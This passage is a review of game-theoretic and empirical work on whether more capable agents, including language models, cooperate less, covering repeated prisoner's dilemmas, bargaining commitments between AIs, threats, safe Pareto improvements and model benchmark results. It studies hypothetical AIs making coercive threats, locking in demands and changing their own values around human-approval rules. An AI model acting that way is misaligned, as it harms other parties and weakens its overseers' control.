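Halpern and Pass charge agents for computation instead of limiting what they can compute. Suppose you get $2 for correctly saying whether a very large number is prime, get $1 for declining to answer, and lose $1,000 for a wrong answer. If working out the answer costs more than $1, you should decline, even if you know how to find it.

Their version of the prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and −3 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player −5. It lasts N rounds, and a payoff in round m counts for δ^m of its face value, with δ between 0.5 and 1. Both players use tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This strategy needs no memory in their model, because each player receives the other's last move as an input. Counting rounds does need memory, which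 costs at least α. The best a player can do by counting is to defect in the last round, which gains 2δ^N. For games of more than two rounds, tit for tat on both sides is therefore an equilibrium if

α ≥ 2δ^N.

For cooperation to be stable when δ = 0.9, the price of memory must be at least 0.70 in a ten-round game but only about 0.01 in a fifty-round game. In a game of fixed length, players gain by counting rounds and defecting if the price is low enough. At any fixed price above zero, cooperation is stable if the game is long enough.

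Halpern and Pass find that when using memory lowers only one player's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which that player uses tit for tat and the other cooperates until the last round, then defects. So even if one agent can use memory without penalty, the pair may lose cooperation only in the final round. They also suggest an experiment in which players see a counter of the remaining rounds. If the counter changes how people play, that would suggest that remembering the round number takes mental effort.

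Mor and Rosenschein argue that unlimited computing power "both allows and requires" backward induction. They study a game that lasts a fixed number of clock ticks, where each comparison a player makes takes one tick. Grim trigger uses its one comparison to check the other player's move. A player who also checked a counter to see when the game would end would miss a turn, and the other player would respond by defecting. They prove that cooperating throughout the game is an equilibrium if mutual cooperation has a positive payoff.

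That protection is much weaker than the one in Neyman's theorem. Mor and Rosenschein assume that a player can compare fewer than log₂ N bits per tick, where N is the number of ticks. In a game of a million ticks, an agent that can compare 20 bits per tick violates this assumption, whereas automata with a million states are well within Neyman's bounds for k = 3. The capability needed to undermine cooperation therefore depends heavily on what was limiting the agents.

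### Information that hurts everyone

Free information never hurts an agent that decides alone, as the farming example showed, but it can hurt every player in a game. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) gives an example by Bassan and colleagues. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then player 2 names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not it matches the card. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

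If neither player has seen the card, player 2 should name the opposite colour to player 1's, because a half chance of $6 is worth $3 and copying is worth only $2. Each player therefore expects $3. If player 1 has seen the card and player 2 knows this, player 1 does best to name the true colour, so player 2 copies it and each gets $2. The table also gives the expected payoffs for other arrangements.

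| Who has seen the card | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Player 1, and player 2 knows | $2 | $2 |
| Player 1, and player 2 has no idea | $6 | $0 |
| Player 2, and player 1 knows | $1 | $4 |
| Both, and both know | $2 | $2 |

Player 1 can't avoid the loss in the second row by ignoring the card and naming a colour at random, because player 2 would still copy and each would still get $2. The loss occurs because player 2 knows that player 1 is informed. If player 1 could look secretly, the information would be worth an extra $3.

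Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, raises an objection that applies to the comparison between the first two rows. He argues that the situations with and without the information should be treated as parts of one larger game, not as two separate games whose equilibria are compared. He proves that in such a game, if only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

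In the card game, suppose player 2 thinks player 1 has seen the card with probability r. An uninformed player 1 names a colour at random, so the named colour is wrong with probability (1 − r)/2. Naming the opposite colour is then worth 6 × (1 − r)/2 = 3(1 − r) to player 2, which is more than the $2 from copying if r is below one third. Player 2 then names the opposite colour, so an informed player 1 gets $6 and an uninformed one expects $3. If r is above one third, player 2 copies and player 1 gets $2 whether or not they have seen the card. Seeing the card never hurts player 1 in this larger game, but being thought likely to have seen it does, even if they haven't looked. Agents widely known to be capable could have the same problem. Lambrecht and colleagues similarly found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation.

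In economics, Hirshleifer (1971) had already pointed out a related problem, that superior information can be profitable for whoever has it without being of any use to society. A secret look at the card, for example, moves $3 from player 2 to player 1 and leaves the total at $6. Hirshleifer also concluded that a whole community should pay nothing to learn together which future state will occur. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes this conclusion and objects that it depends on an idealised picture of economic behaviour.

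Public information can do harm if it arrives before people can insure each other. Suppose a flood will destroy one of two farmers' crops, each equally likely, and each crop is worth 100. Each farmer values an amount of money x at √x, so extra money matters less the more a farmer has. If they agree in advance to share the surviving crop, each gets 50, which they value at about 7.1. If a perfect forecast arrives first, the farmer who will be spared has no selfish reason to share, so each farmer's expected value before the forecast is ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. The forecast does no harm if they sign the agreement before it arrives, and it could help if it came early enough to save the crop.

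An outsider can also use information to influence a game. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven", someone who knows something relevant to the players but does not take part. They ask which outcomes the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. In the card game, if the maven openly shows the card to player 1, each player is $1 worse off. If the maven openly shows it only to player 2, player 1 is $2 worse off and player 2 is $1 better off. Player 1 would pay up to $2 to prevent that, so the maven could profit by promising to reveal nothing.

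These results do not hold in every game. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that more information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It also cannot hurt players with identical interests if they coordinate well. The harm arises when interests partly conflict, as they do in most bargaining. *Positive value of information in games* identifies a class of games in which more information helps everyone, including games where one outcome is best for all players. When the feasible payoffs involve a trade-off between players, one can construct a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers less information.

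The effect of changing the information in a game is also often ambiguous. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) notes that the games before and after the change may each have several equilibria, so the apparent effect depends on which equilibrium one picks from each. The card game avoids this problem because all its equilibria give the same expected payoffs.

### What the results depend on

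The ten-round argument depends on the players knowing which round is last. Suppose instead that after every round there is a constant probability γ of another. Against grim trigger, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if γ is at least one half. Foresight then supports cooperation, because an agent that considers only the current round sees that defecting gains it 2 but overlooks the later losses.

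A smaller penalty for memory can also help cooperation if the game has no known end. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) studies automata in an infinitely repeated game where each state an automaton has reduces its payoff. When two grim triggers play each other, they never use their punishment states, so each could raise its payoff by dropping that state and always cooperating. But two players who always cooperate are not in equilibrium, because each would gain by defecting. The paper finds that players can sustain cooperation if they must first complete a series of mutual defections, which gives them a reason to keep the extra states.

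For the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0, their formula gives a maximum price of

max over N of (2N − 2) / (N(N + 1)) = 1/3

point per state, where N is the length of the password. Above that price, no equilibrium leads to lasting mutual cooperation, and above 2 points only mutual defection remains. So when memory becomes cheaper, cooperation becomes possible in a game without a known end, whereas in the finite game of Halpern and Pass it can break down. There is a catch, however. If players can redesign their automata during the game, they will drop the password states once they have used them, and lasting mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium at any positive price.

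Besides skill, backward induction requires each player to be confident that the other is selfish and rational, that the other is confident of the same thing, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can explain why players cooperate even when they know when the game will end.

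A small doubt that the other agent will always defect can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B plays grim trigger for ten rounds, and otherwise expects B to defect throughout. If A always defects, its expected payoff is 14p + 10(1 − p). If A instead cooperates in round one, then copies B's previous move until it defects in round ten, its expected payoff is 32p + 9(1 − p). The second plan is better whenever p exceeds 1/19, or about 5%. A selfish B that knows this has a reason to imitate grim trigger for a while. Better insight into other agents can therefore prevent cooperation with those that are only imitating grim trigger, but make it safer to cooperate with those that really play it.

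Binding agreements remove the problem more directly. If each player in the ten-round game deposits 3 points and loses them by defecting first, a last-round defection gains 2 points and loses 3. Both can then cooperate throughout and keep their 30 points. In the card game, an informed player 1 could choose its colour by flipping a coin that both players can see. Player 2 would know that the choice contained no information about the card and would name the opposite colour, so each would again expect $3. Player 1 has to prove that it is ignoring what it knows, which a more capable agent might be able to do.

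### Cooperation that falls and then rises

Suppose agents first learn to count rounds, then to reason further back from the end, and finally to make binding agreements. In the ten-round game, the most that each can earn in equilibrium starts at 30, falls to 10 and returns to 30. The agents become less cooperative because they get better at pursuing the same goal, not because they become more selfish, and they become more cooperative again once they can make binding agreements.

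Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a game in which simulation could restore cooperation. Player 1 may give $10 to player 2, who receives three times that amount and can return any part of it. A selfish player 2 would return nothing, so a player 1 who foresees this gives nothing. But suppose player 1 can first simulate player 2 to see what it would do. Player 2 cannot tell whether it is in the simulation, so it may decide to return $15 so that player 1 gives it the money in reality. Player 1 then gains $5 and player 2 gains $15. Programs that read each other's code could similarly cooperate even in the last of ten rounds.

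A fall in cooperation followed by a rise refutes the monotonicity assumption for the tendency to cooperate in these games. It does not refute Dafoe's super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, which concerns only very advanced agents. The fall depends on the order in which agents gain their abilities. If they can make binding agreements before they learn to count rounds, they can earn 30 each all along.

In these models, the rise in cooperation is less certain than the fall, because new abilities make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Conitzer and Oesterheld report experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in repeated games and in games between programs, although both kinds of game have cooperative equilibria. They also describe a model of players on a social network in which gradual changes to the parameters caused a sudden switch from everyone cooperating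 to nobody cooperating. If gradual increases in capability can have a similar effect, testing slightly weaker agents might give little warning of a collapse.

Agents that can foresee the collapse would have a strong reason to prevent it. In the ten-round game, each would be willing to give up as many as 20 points for an agreement that raised its earnings from 10 to 30. But even if the agents can predict the collapse by backward induction, they would still need someone to hold their deposits.

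## Can stronger commitment make conflict worse or close off later cooperation?

Binding agreements would let the players of the ten-round game keep their 30 points each. But an agent that can bind itself to a fair deal can also bind itself to a threat or an excessive demand, and may be unable to undo this later. Clifton and colleagues argue that even extremely capable AGIs may sometimes fight conflicts that leave all of them worse off. Building on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why states go to war, they trace such conflicts between rational agents to private information, an inability to commit to peace, and miscoordination. Agents may also value fighting for its own sake.

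### Which causes of conflict can greater capability remove?

Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is in the same dispute over a resource worth 100, where each side loses 10 if they fight. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong. A strong B wins a fight 70% of the time and so expects 60 from it, while a weak B wins 30% of the time and expects 20. If A offers 60, B accepts whether strong or weak, and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A expects only 20. The low offer is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 to A on average, which is more than 40, so A makes it and accepts a 30% risk of a fight.

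If a strong B could prove its strength, any offer between 60 and 80 would leave both at least as well off as fighting. When agents can prove their strength, sometimes every agent's strength becomes known. The strongest agents reveal theirs so that others will give in. Observers then infer that anyone still silent is weaker, which gives the next strongest a reason to reveal theirs too. This fails when the proof would also expose a vulnerability. AGIs might avoid this problem by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the deal requires.

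An inability to commit can cause war even when both sides have complete information. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and A loses 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. A would win today with probability 0.7, so it expects 60 from attacking now. But B is growing, and next year A's chance of winning will be only 0.3, so B could then hold A to a settlement worth 20. B can promise today to stay generous, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, so A attacks now. A binding promise from B would prevent the war.

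Agents that have no private information and can make any commitment may still fail to coordinate. Each may commit to a demand based on a guess about what the other will demand, and the guess can be wrong. More commitment power doesn't remove this uncertainty, because at least one agent still has to choose a commitment before knowing the other's.

Greater skill also doesn't change an agent's preferences, and even mild spite narrows the range of deals both sides will accept. In the original dispute, any division that gave A between 60 and 80 suited both sides. If each side counts every unit the other loses as half a unit gained, the range shrinks to between about 67 and 73. If each counts it as a full unit, only a division that gives A exactly 70 remains. Clifton and colleagues point out that training could produce such preferences by rewarding agents for doing better than their opponents,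 because an agent can raise its relative score by harming a rival even if it also loses something itself.

| Cause of conflict | Ability that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Verifiable disclosure | Facts too costly to compute or check |
| Inability to commit to peace | Binding promises | Promises that others cannot verify |
| Miscoordination | Conditional commitments, which help in part | Uncertainty about others' commitments |
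| Conflict-prone preferences | None that leaves the preferences unchanged | A narrow range of acceptable deals, or none |

Even very advanced agents may not achieve perfect disclosure. Clifton and colleagues imagine two complex AGI civilisations whose willingness to fight depends on so many factors that only computationally intensive simulations could reveal it. As the civilisations become more capable, they may get better at running simulations but also harder to simulate.

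### When partial gains make things worse

Perfect commitment and disclosure might eliminate conflicts caused by private information and the inability to commit, but Clifton and colleagues warn that smaller improvements could increase these conflicts, for example by encouraging agents to make more threats. They report that unpublished game-theoretic modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, supports this.

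A toy model shows how it could happen. An agent demands 20 from a target and threatens to harm it if it refuses. Carrying out the threat costs the target 50 and the threatener 10. Three in ten targets never give in. The rest give in if refusing would cost them more than 20 on average. Let c be the probability that the threatener's commitment really binds it to carry out the threat. An ordinary target gives in if 50c > 20, which means that c must exceed 0.4. Below that level nobody pays, so threats are pointless. Above it, the threatener's average gain is

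0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × c × 10 = 14 − 3c,

which is positive for every c up to 1. The threatener therefore threatens everyone, and the average joint loss from threats it carries out is 0.3 × c × 60 = 18c.

| Credibility of the threat (c) | Threatener can see who will refuse | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 0 |
| 0.5 | No | 9 |
| 1 | No | 18 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 |

Better commitment raises the loss from 0 to 18, and only perfect disclosure brings it back to 0. In the last row, the threatener leaves the stubborn targets alone and threatens only those who will pay. There is no conflict, but the targets who pay still lose 20 each, so the absence of conflict does not show that agents are cooperating for mutual benefit.

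The result depends on how many targets are stubborn. If every target gives in to a credible threat, the threatener never has to carry one out and the loss is always zero. If nearly all targets refuse, making threats no longer benefits the threatener. The model therefore shows that better commitment can increase conflict, but not how often it will. The frequency depends largely on whether agents become able to make threats before they can tell who will resist them.

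### Two AIs that both demand 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each build a successor locked into demanding 60% of some resource. Because it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that their demands add up to 120%.

Whether an AI should take this risk depends on what it expects of the other. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and two AIs that stay flexible split it equally. If only one locks in, the other sees this in time to accept 40. If both lock in, they fight and each ends up with 10. Let p be the probability that the other AI locks in. The expected payoffs are

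- lock in: 10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p
- stay flexible: 40p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 10p

Locking in is better if the chance that the other AI will lock in is below 25%. If each AI puts that chance at 20%, it expects 50 from locking in and 48 from staying flexible. So both lock in, and each gets 10. Both calculated correctly but underestimated the other's willingness to take the same gamble. If neither had been able to make binding demands, each would have got 50.

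DiGiovanni argues that letting each AI withdraw its demand if it finds the other's incompatible may not solve the problem, because an AI known to back down invites high demands. In the example, an AI facing such an opponent can lock in 60 without risk. Each AI would like the other's commitment to be revocable but has a reason to make its own unconditional. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents whose first commitments clash move to a second bargaining process, then a third if necessary. Agents could still disagree about these fallbacks.

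Instant verification would prevent this accident, but it would also reward whoever commits first. An AI might then rush to make a crude demand before it has thought of a better arrangement. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers the opposite tactic, in which an AI stops itself from learning about the other's commitments. Locking in a high demand works only if the opponent learns of it and gives way, so an opponent that can't learn of it removes the incentive to lock one in. But if both AIs use this tactic, each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

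DiGiovanni's model lets agents gain abilities over time and make partial commitments, such as handing later decisions to a successor that follows a chosen decision theory. It doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium. Many results about commitment, including the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, show that good equilibria exist. The two AIs in the example have good equilibria, such as one in which the first locks in and the second stays flexible, but nothing determines which AI should give way.

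### The danger of gaining abilities in the wrong order

An AI can be dangerous when it has only some of the abilities that would together make it safe. Clifton and colleagues worry that early AGIs, or their predecessors, may be able to start destructive conflicts long before they can inspect an opponent's inner workings, design complete successors, or examine their own thinking well enough to foresee a conflict. During that period, they might be little better than humans at proving their intentions or making binding promises, even if they are far better at fighting.

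The length of the gap can matter more than the abilities at the end of it. If each year of the gap carries a 5% risk of catastrophic war, the total risk over ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If inspection tools arrive first, there is no gap. Competition can lengthen the gap, because building a more transparent successor takes time and effort that a rival may put into gaining power.

In the ten-round game, cooperation recovered once the players could make binding agreements. But a destructive war before then may leave no survivors, or only a winner with no one to cooperate with.

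### Making failed bargaining less costly

Some proposals accept that agents will sometimes fail to agree and try to make the failure cheaper. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. If p stands for the agents' original strategies, f(p) for the changed ones and uᵢ for the payoff of agent i, then f must satisfy

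uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p under consideration,

with a strict gain for somebody in at least some cases. The agents do not have to agree on what a fair division would be, or to estimate how likely the original strategies are to fail.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, where two players send representatives to settle a territorial dispute. Each representative can raise an army or not, and can demand the territory or hold back. Arming is always better for an individual player, so by default both arm and get these payoffs:

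| | Other demands | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The players can instead tell their representatives not to arm, but to treat a clash, where both demand the territory, as if it were still worth −3 to each side. The representatives then face the same choices as before and have no reason to play differently. But a clash now actually gives each player 1, while the other payoffs stay the same. In one equilibrium of the armed game, each side demands the territory with probability one quarter, and each player expects 0.75. Under the new instructions, the same play gives each player an expected 1. The gain is larger if the representatives clash more often, and the players are no worse off if they never clash.

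A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them a year later. An agent builds a successor that also cares about something harmless, such as preventing anyone from simulating clouds. The successor gives in to threats to simulate clouds exactly as often as it would to threats against its original goal.

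If the target in the toy model gives in to the threat half the time, it loses 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 on average, and the threatener gains 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the threatener loses only 9 by simulating clouds, it gains 5.5 on average by threatening to do that instead. Carrying out this threat doesn't harm the target's original goal, so the target's average loss falls to 10. Both do better, and the threatener has no reason to return to the harmful threat.

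Agents could also bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to replace any real war with a simulated one. In the original dispute between A and B, a simulation with the same odds would be worth 10 more to each side than the war, because there would be no fighting. As with drawing lots, something must bind the loser to accept the result, and both sides must also trust the simulation.

### How early choices could rule these solutions out

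Everyone gains if all the agents adopt a safe Pareto improvement, but an individual agent may still refuse, mainly for fear that its partner will bargain harder once failure does less harm. If the successor in the clouds example knew that the threatened harm was trivial and gave in only one time in ten, the threatener would expect a payoff of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 9 = −6.1 and would go back to making harmful threats. A partner may also fear that its willingness to take part will encourage those that do not, and agents may insist on different safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2026 post on when agents can overcome these obstacles.

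In *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé model agents that read one another's programs and propose alternatives to conflict when their demands clash. They prove that, under certain conditions, each agent prefers to take part. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that, if all the agents use these strategies, each does at least as well as if it had fully given in and accepted its least preferred trade. But the proof assumes that agents commit independently, can verify how others would have responded to different commitments, and do not expect those who opt out to punish those who take part. In his research agenda, DiGiovanni treats these assumptions as open to question and suspects that the first may be unnecessary.

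DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways in which agents or their developers could lose the opportunity to use a safe Pareto improvement. In one, incentive lock-out, the agents can still carry out the improvement, but an earlier choice has given someone a reason to refuse. Suppose an AI sets its demands knowing that it will adopt a surrogate goal later. It can demand too much, since any threat carried out will target a goal it does not yet care about. Others can see this and may refuse to cooperate. If the AI adopts the surrogate goal first, it has a stake in those threats when it chooses its demands.

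One possible test requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not its partner takes part. A stricter test also requires that the agent would have demanded that amount if it had known beforehand that the partner would refuse. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its partner takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the partner would refuse, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers have not settled which test partners would apply, so developers may not know which early decisions to avoid.

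In implementation lock-out, an agent can no longer make the change. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. The rule protects against AIs that drift away from human goals. But if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Developers might preserve the option by making an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is available to consult, but they would have to think of it beforehand and make sure an AI could not abuse it.

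Advanced AIs would have strong reasons to avoid these mistakes, and DiGiovanni accepts that they will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but questions how reliable that default is. DiGiovanni doubts that general progress in AI will necessarily bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans for testing whether models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements.

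Waiting to commit can also rule out cooperation. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty and disappear once the parties learn more. The two farmers, for example, could insure each other only before the flood forecast. A general rule against early commitments would prevent such deals along with the harmful ones. An agent would need to commit early to sharing risks while remaining able to revise how it bargains.

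### Do attitudes to decision theory correct themselves?

An AI's decision theory could also affect whether it accepts a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni's agenda cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves. Chi Nguyen, Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld give a version of this argument in a funding proposal on Manifund, a research fundraising website. An agent judges changes to its decision theory using the one it already has. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, will want its successors to reason in much the same way. Greater intelligence helps it apply its current theory but doesn't necessarily lead it to a different one. The same holds for other decision theories.

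*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that follows causal decision theory and can change its decision procedure at time 1. At time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy can change its own procedure, and at time 4 the copies play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Causal decision theory recommends that the agent change its procedure at time 1 so that it cooperates with its copies, because this will cause both copies to cooperate and each will get a payoff of 3 instead of 1. If the agent misses this chance, both copies will defect, because at time 3 neither can influence the other and each concludes that becoming cooperative would only let the other exploit it.

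So causal decision theory recommends a partial correction. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes this as advice to stop using the theory in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. The paper treats this inconsistency as a serious flaw, although some causal decision theorists accept it as rational. An agent that changes itself early enough would do well in all similar dilemmas that begin afterwards. It would keep losing out in dealings with agents whose resemblance to it dates from before the change, such as copies made earlier. How much this matters depends on how common such dealings turn out to be.

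Evidence from language models is more hopeful. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues tested models on questions with agreed answers and on questions that divide decision theorists, including problems in which an agent faces a near-copy of itself. On the disputed questions, models that did better on the agreed ones tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends cooperating with a near-copy. Attitudes differed considerably between models but were fairly consistent across types of question.

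This trend across models does not refute the argument that such attitudes persist, because the models did not choose their successors' decision theories. Differences in training data could explain both the models' skill and opinions. Their answers to questions about decisions are also weaker evidence than how they act when something is at stake. If the trend continues, though, the first AIs able to shape their successors may start with attitudes more favourable to cooperation.

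Training could have the opposite effect. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld expect most reinforcement learning among several agents to produce behaviour typical of causal decision theory. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. Suppose ten copies of a model play the prisoner's dilemma against one another, and nine cooperate while one defects. Each cooperator gets 3 points against each of the other eight cooperators and 0 against the defector, an average of about 2.67, while the defector averages 5. Training that favours above-average scores therefore strengthens defection, and can keep doing so until all ten copies defect and average 1 point each. Developers might want this result, because copies that do not cooperate with one another are easier to control.

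## Do stronger language models cooperate less in social dilemmas?

Researchers have had language models play the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and similar games many thousands of times. Early comparisons found that reasoning models usually cooperated less than non-reasoning models, often much less. Later work found that cooperation also differs between developers' models in ways that reasoning does not explain, and that some newer models cooperate more than their predecessors.

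### Models that think first and give less

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model from 2024, play one round of a four-player public goods game. Contributions were doubled and divided equally, as in the earlier example, and each player could contribute all its points or none. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately, but in only 33 of 100 when it first worked through the problem in 15 steps. It wrote these steps itself, and in one trial with fewer steps, the last was to consider uncertainty and ensure its self-interest.

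Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models from four developers with their reasoning counterparts. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Ordinary model / reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

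Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, by 3 to 98 points. Claude's gap was among the smallest, and the Claude comparison is the cleanest because the same model played with extended thinking on and off. DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning.

The reasoning model o1 also enforced cooperation less often than GPT-4o. When the models could pay to punish someone who had treated a third party unfairly, GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. For DeepSeek and Claude, reasoning increased some kinds of punishment and reduced others.

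In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In groups with two of each model, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gave less as the game went on. Li and Shirado compare this to a finding by Rand and colleagues that people who decide faster give more. The proposed explanation is that people cooperate by intuition and suppress the impulse when they reflect, but psychologists still debate the finding.

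People often sustain cooperation by rewarding and punishing one another, so Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models the same opportunity. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put into that group's pot. The game multiplied each pot by 1.6 and shared it among the group's members. Members of one group could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for.

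Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model from Meta, contributed 94% of its tokens on average, slightly more than the people in the experiment that inspired the design. Three other non-reasoning models contributed between 69% and 74%. The reasoning models ranged from 27% for o1-mini to 63% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that agents in successful groups tended to justify their choices by appealing to the common good, while those in failing groups tried to maximise their own payoffs.

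Within o3-mini, however, agents contributed more at higher reasoning effort: 46% at low effort, 55% at medium and 63% at high. The results at high effort varied widely, so the trend is uncertain. The high-effort agents also earned the least of any model, 554 tokens over the game compared with 660 at low effort. They used almost as much punishment as reward. Each token spent on punishment leaves the two agents involved four tokens poorer in total, which may explain why the high-effort agents earned less despite contributing more.

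### Developers that move in opposite directions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models scored similarly on coordination and on tests of how many steps ahead they reasoned. But in social dilemmas, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than did its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

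Across generations, OpenAI's small models became less cooperative while Google's became more so.

| Developer | Model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

The two columns of figures do not both fall, as they should if greater capability alone reduced cooperation. OpenAI's decline also did not extend to its larger GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%. Extended thinking made almost no difference in the two models that Affonso tested with and without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking and 28.5% without, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point.

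Affonso suggests that models learn similar strategic skills because their initial training data overlap, while each developer's later training shapes how willing they are to cooperate. The data fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, since nobody varied the training. The ranking also partly reflects which opponents each model faced, because a model that returns cooperation will appear more cooperative if its opponents cooperate more. The smaller models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit for tat, while the strongest models played only fixed strategies, once per combination.

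How much a model cooperates depends heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's one-round prisoner's dilemmas but in 8.3% of Affonso's mostly repeated games. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most in the experiment with rewards and punishments, but in Affonso's tests it cooperated 14% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 22% after an opponent had defected. A single cooperation rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave under other rules or with other partners. Changes in wording can also have large effects.

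The players in Affonso's ten-round games knew when the game would end, so the games test backward induction directly. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. An agent that reasoned back only one step from the end would play this way. The pattern also fits Kreps and colleagues' account, in which a selfish player imitates a cooperator until the end. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

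### When models remember more

Longer memory should help cooperation in a game with no known end, since players can respond to each other's past behaviour only if they remember it. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models in four social dilemmas. Copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The prompt stated this chance and told the players to maximise their long-term total. The experiments varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

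With no history, the models mostly defected. Seeing two past rounds sharply increased cooperation in most of them, but longer histories often reduced it again. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51% to 9.5%, and its earnings fell by about 40%. Of the 28 combinations of model and game, 18 showed such a decline. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more regardless of the length of the history.

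Liu and colleagues argue that one stray defection provokes retaliation, and that models given a long record still see both dozens of rounds later. To test whether the record's content caused the decline in cooperation, they replaced it with an invented history of cooperation of the same length, and cooperation largely recovered. The decline was also often smaller when the models answered without reasoning, so reasoning about a history of defection seems to reduce cooperation further.

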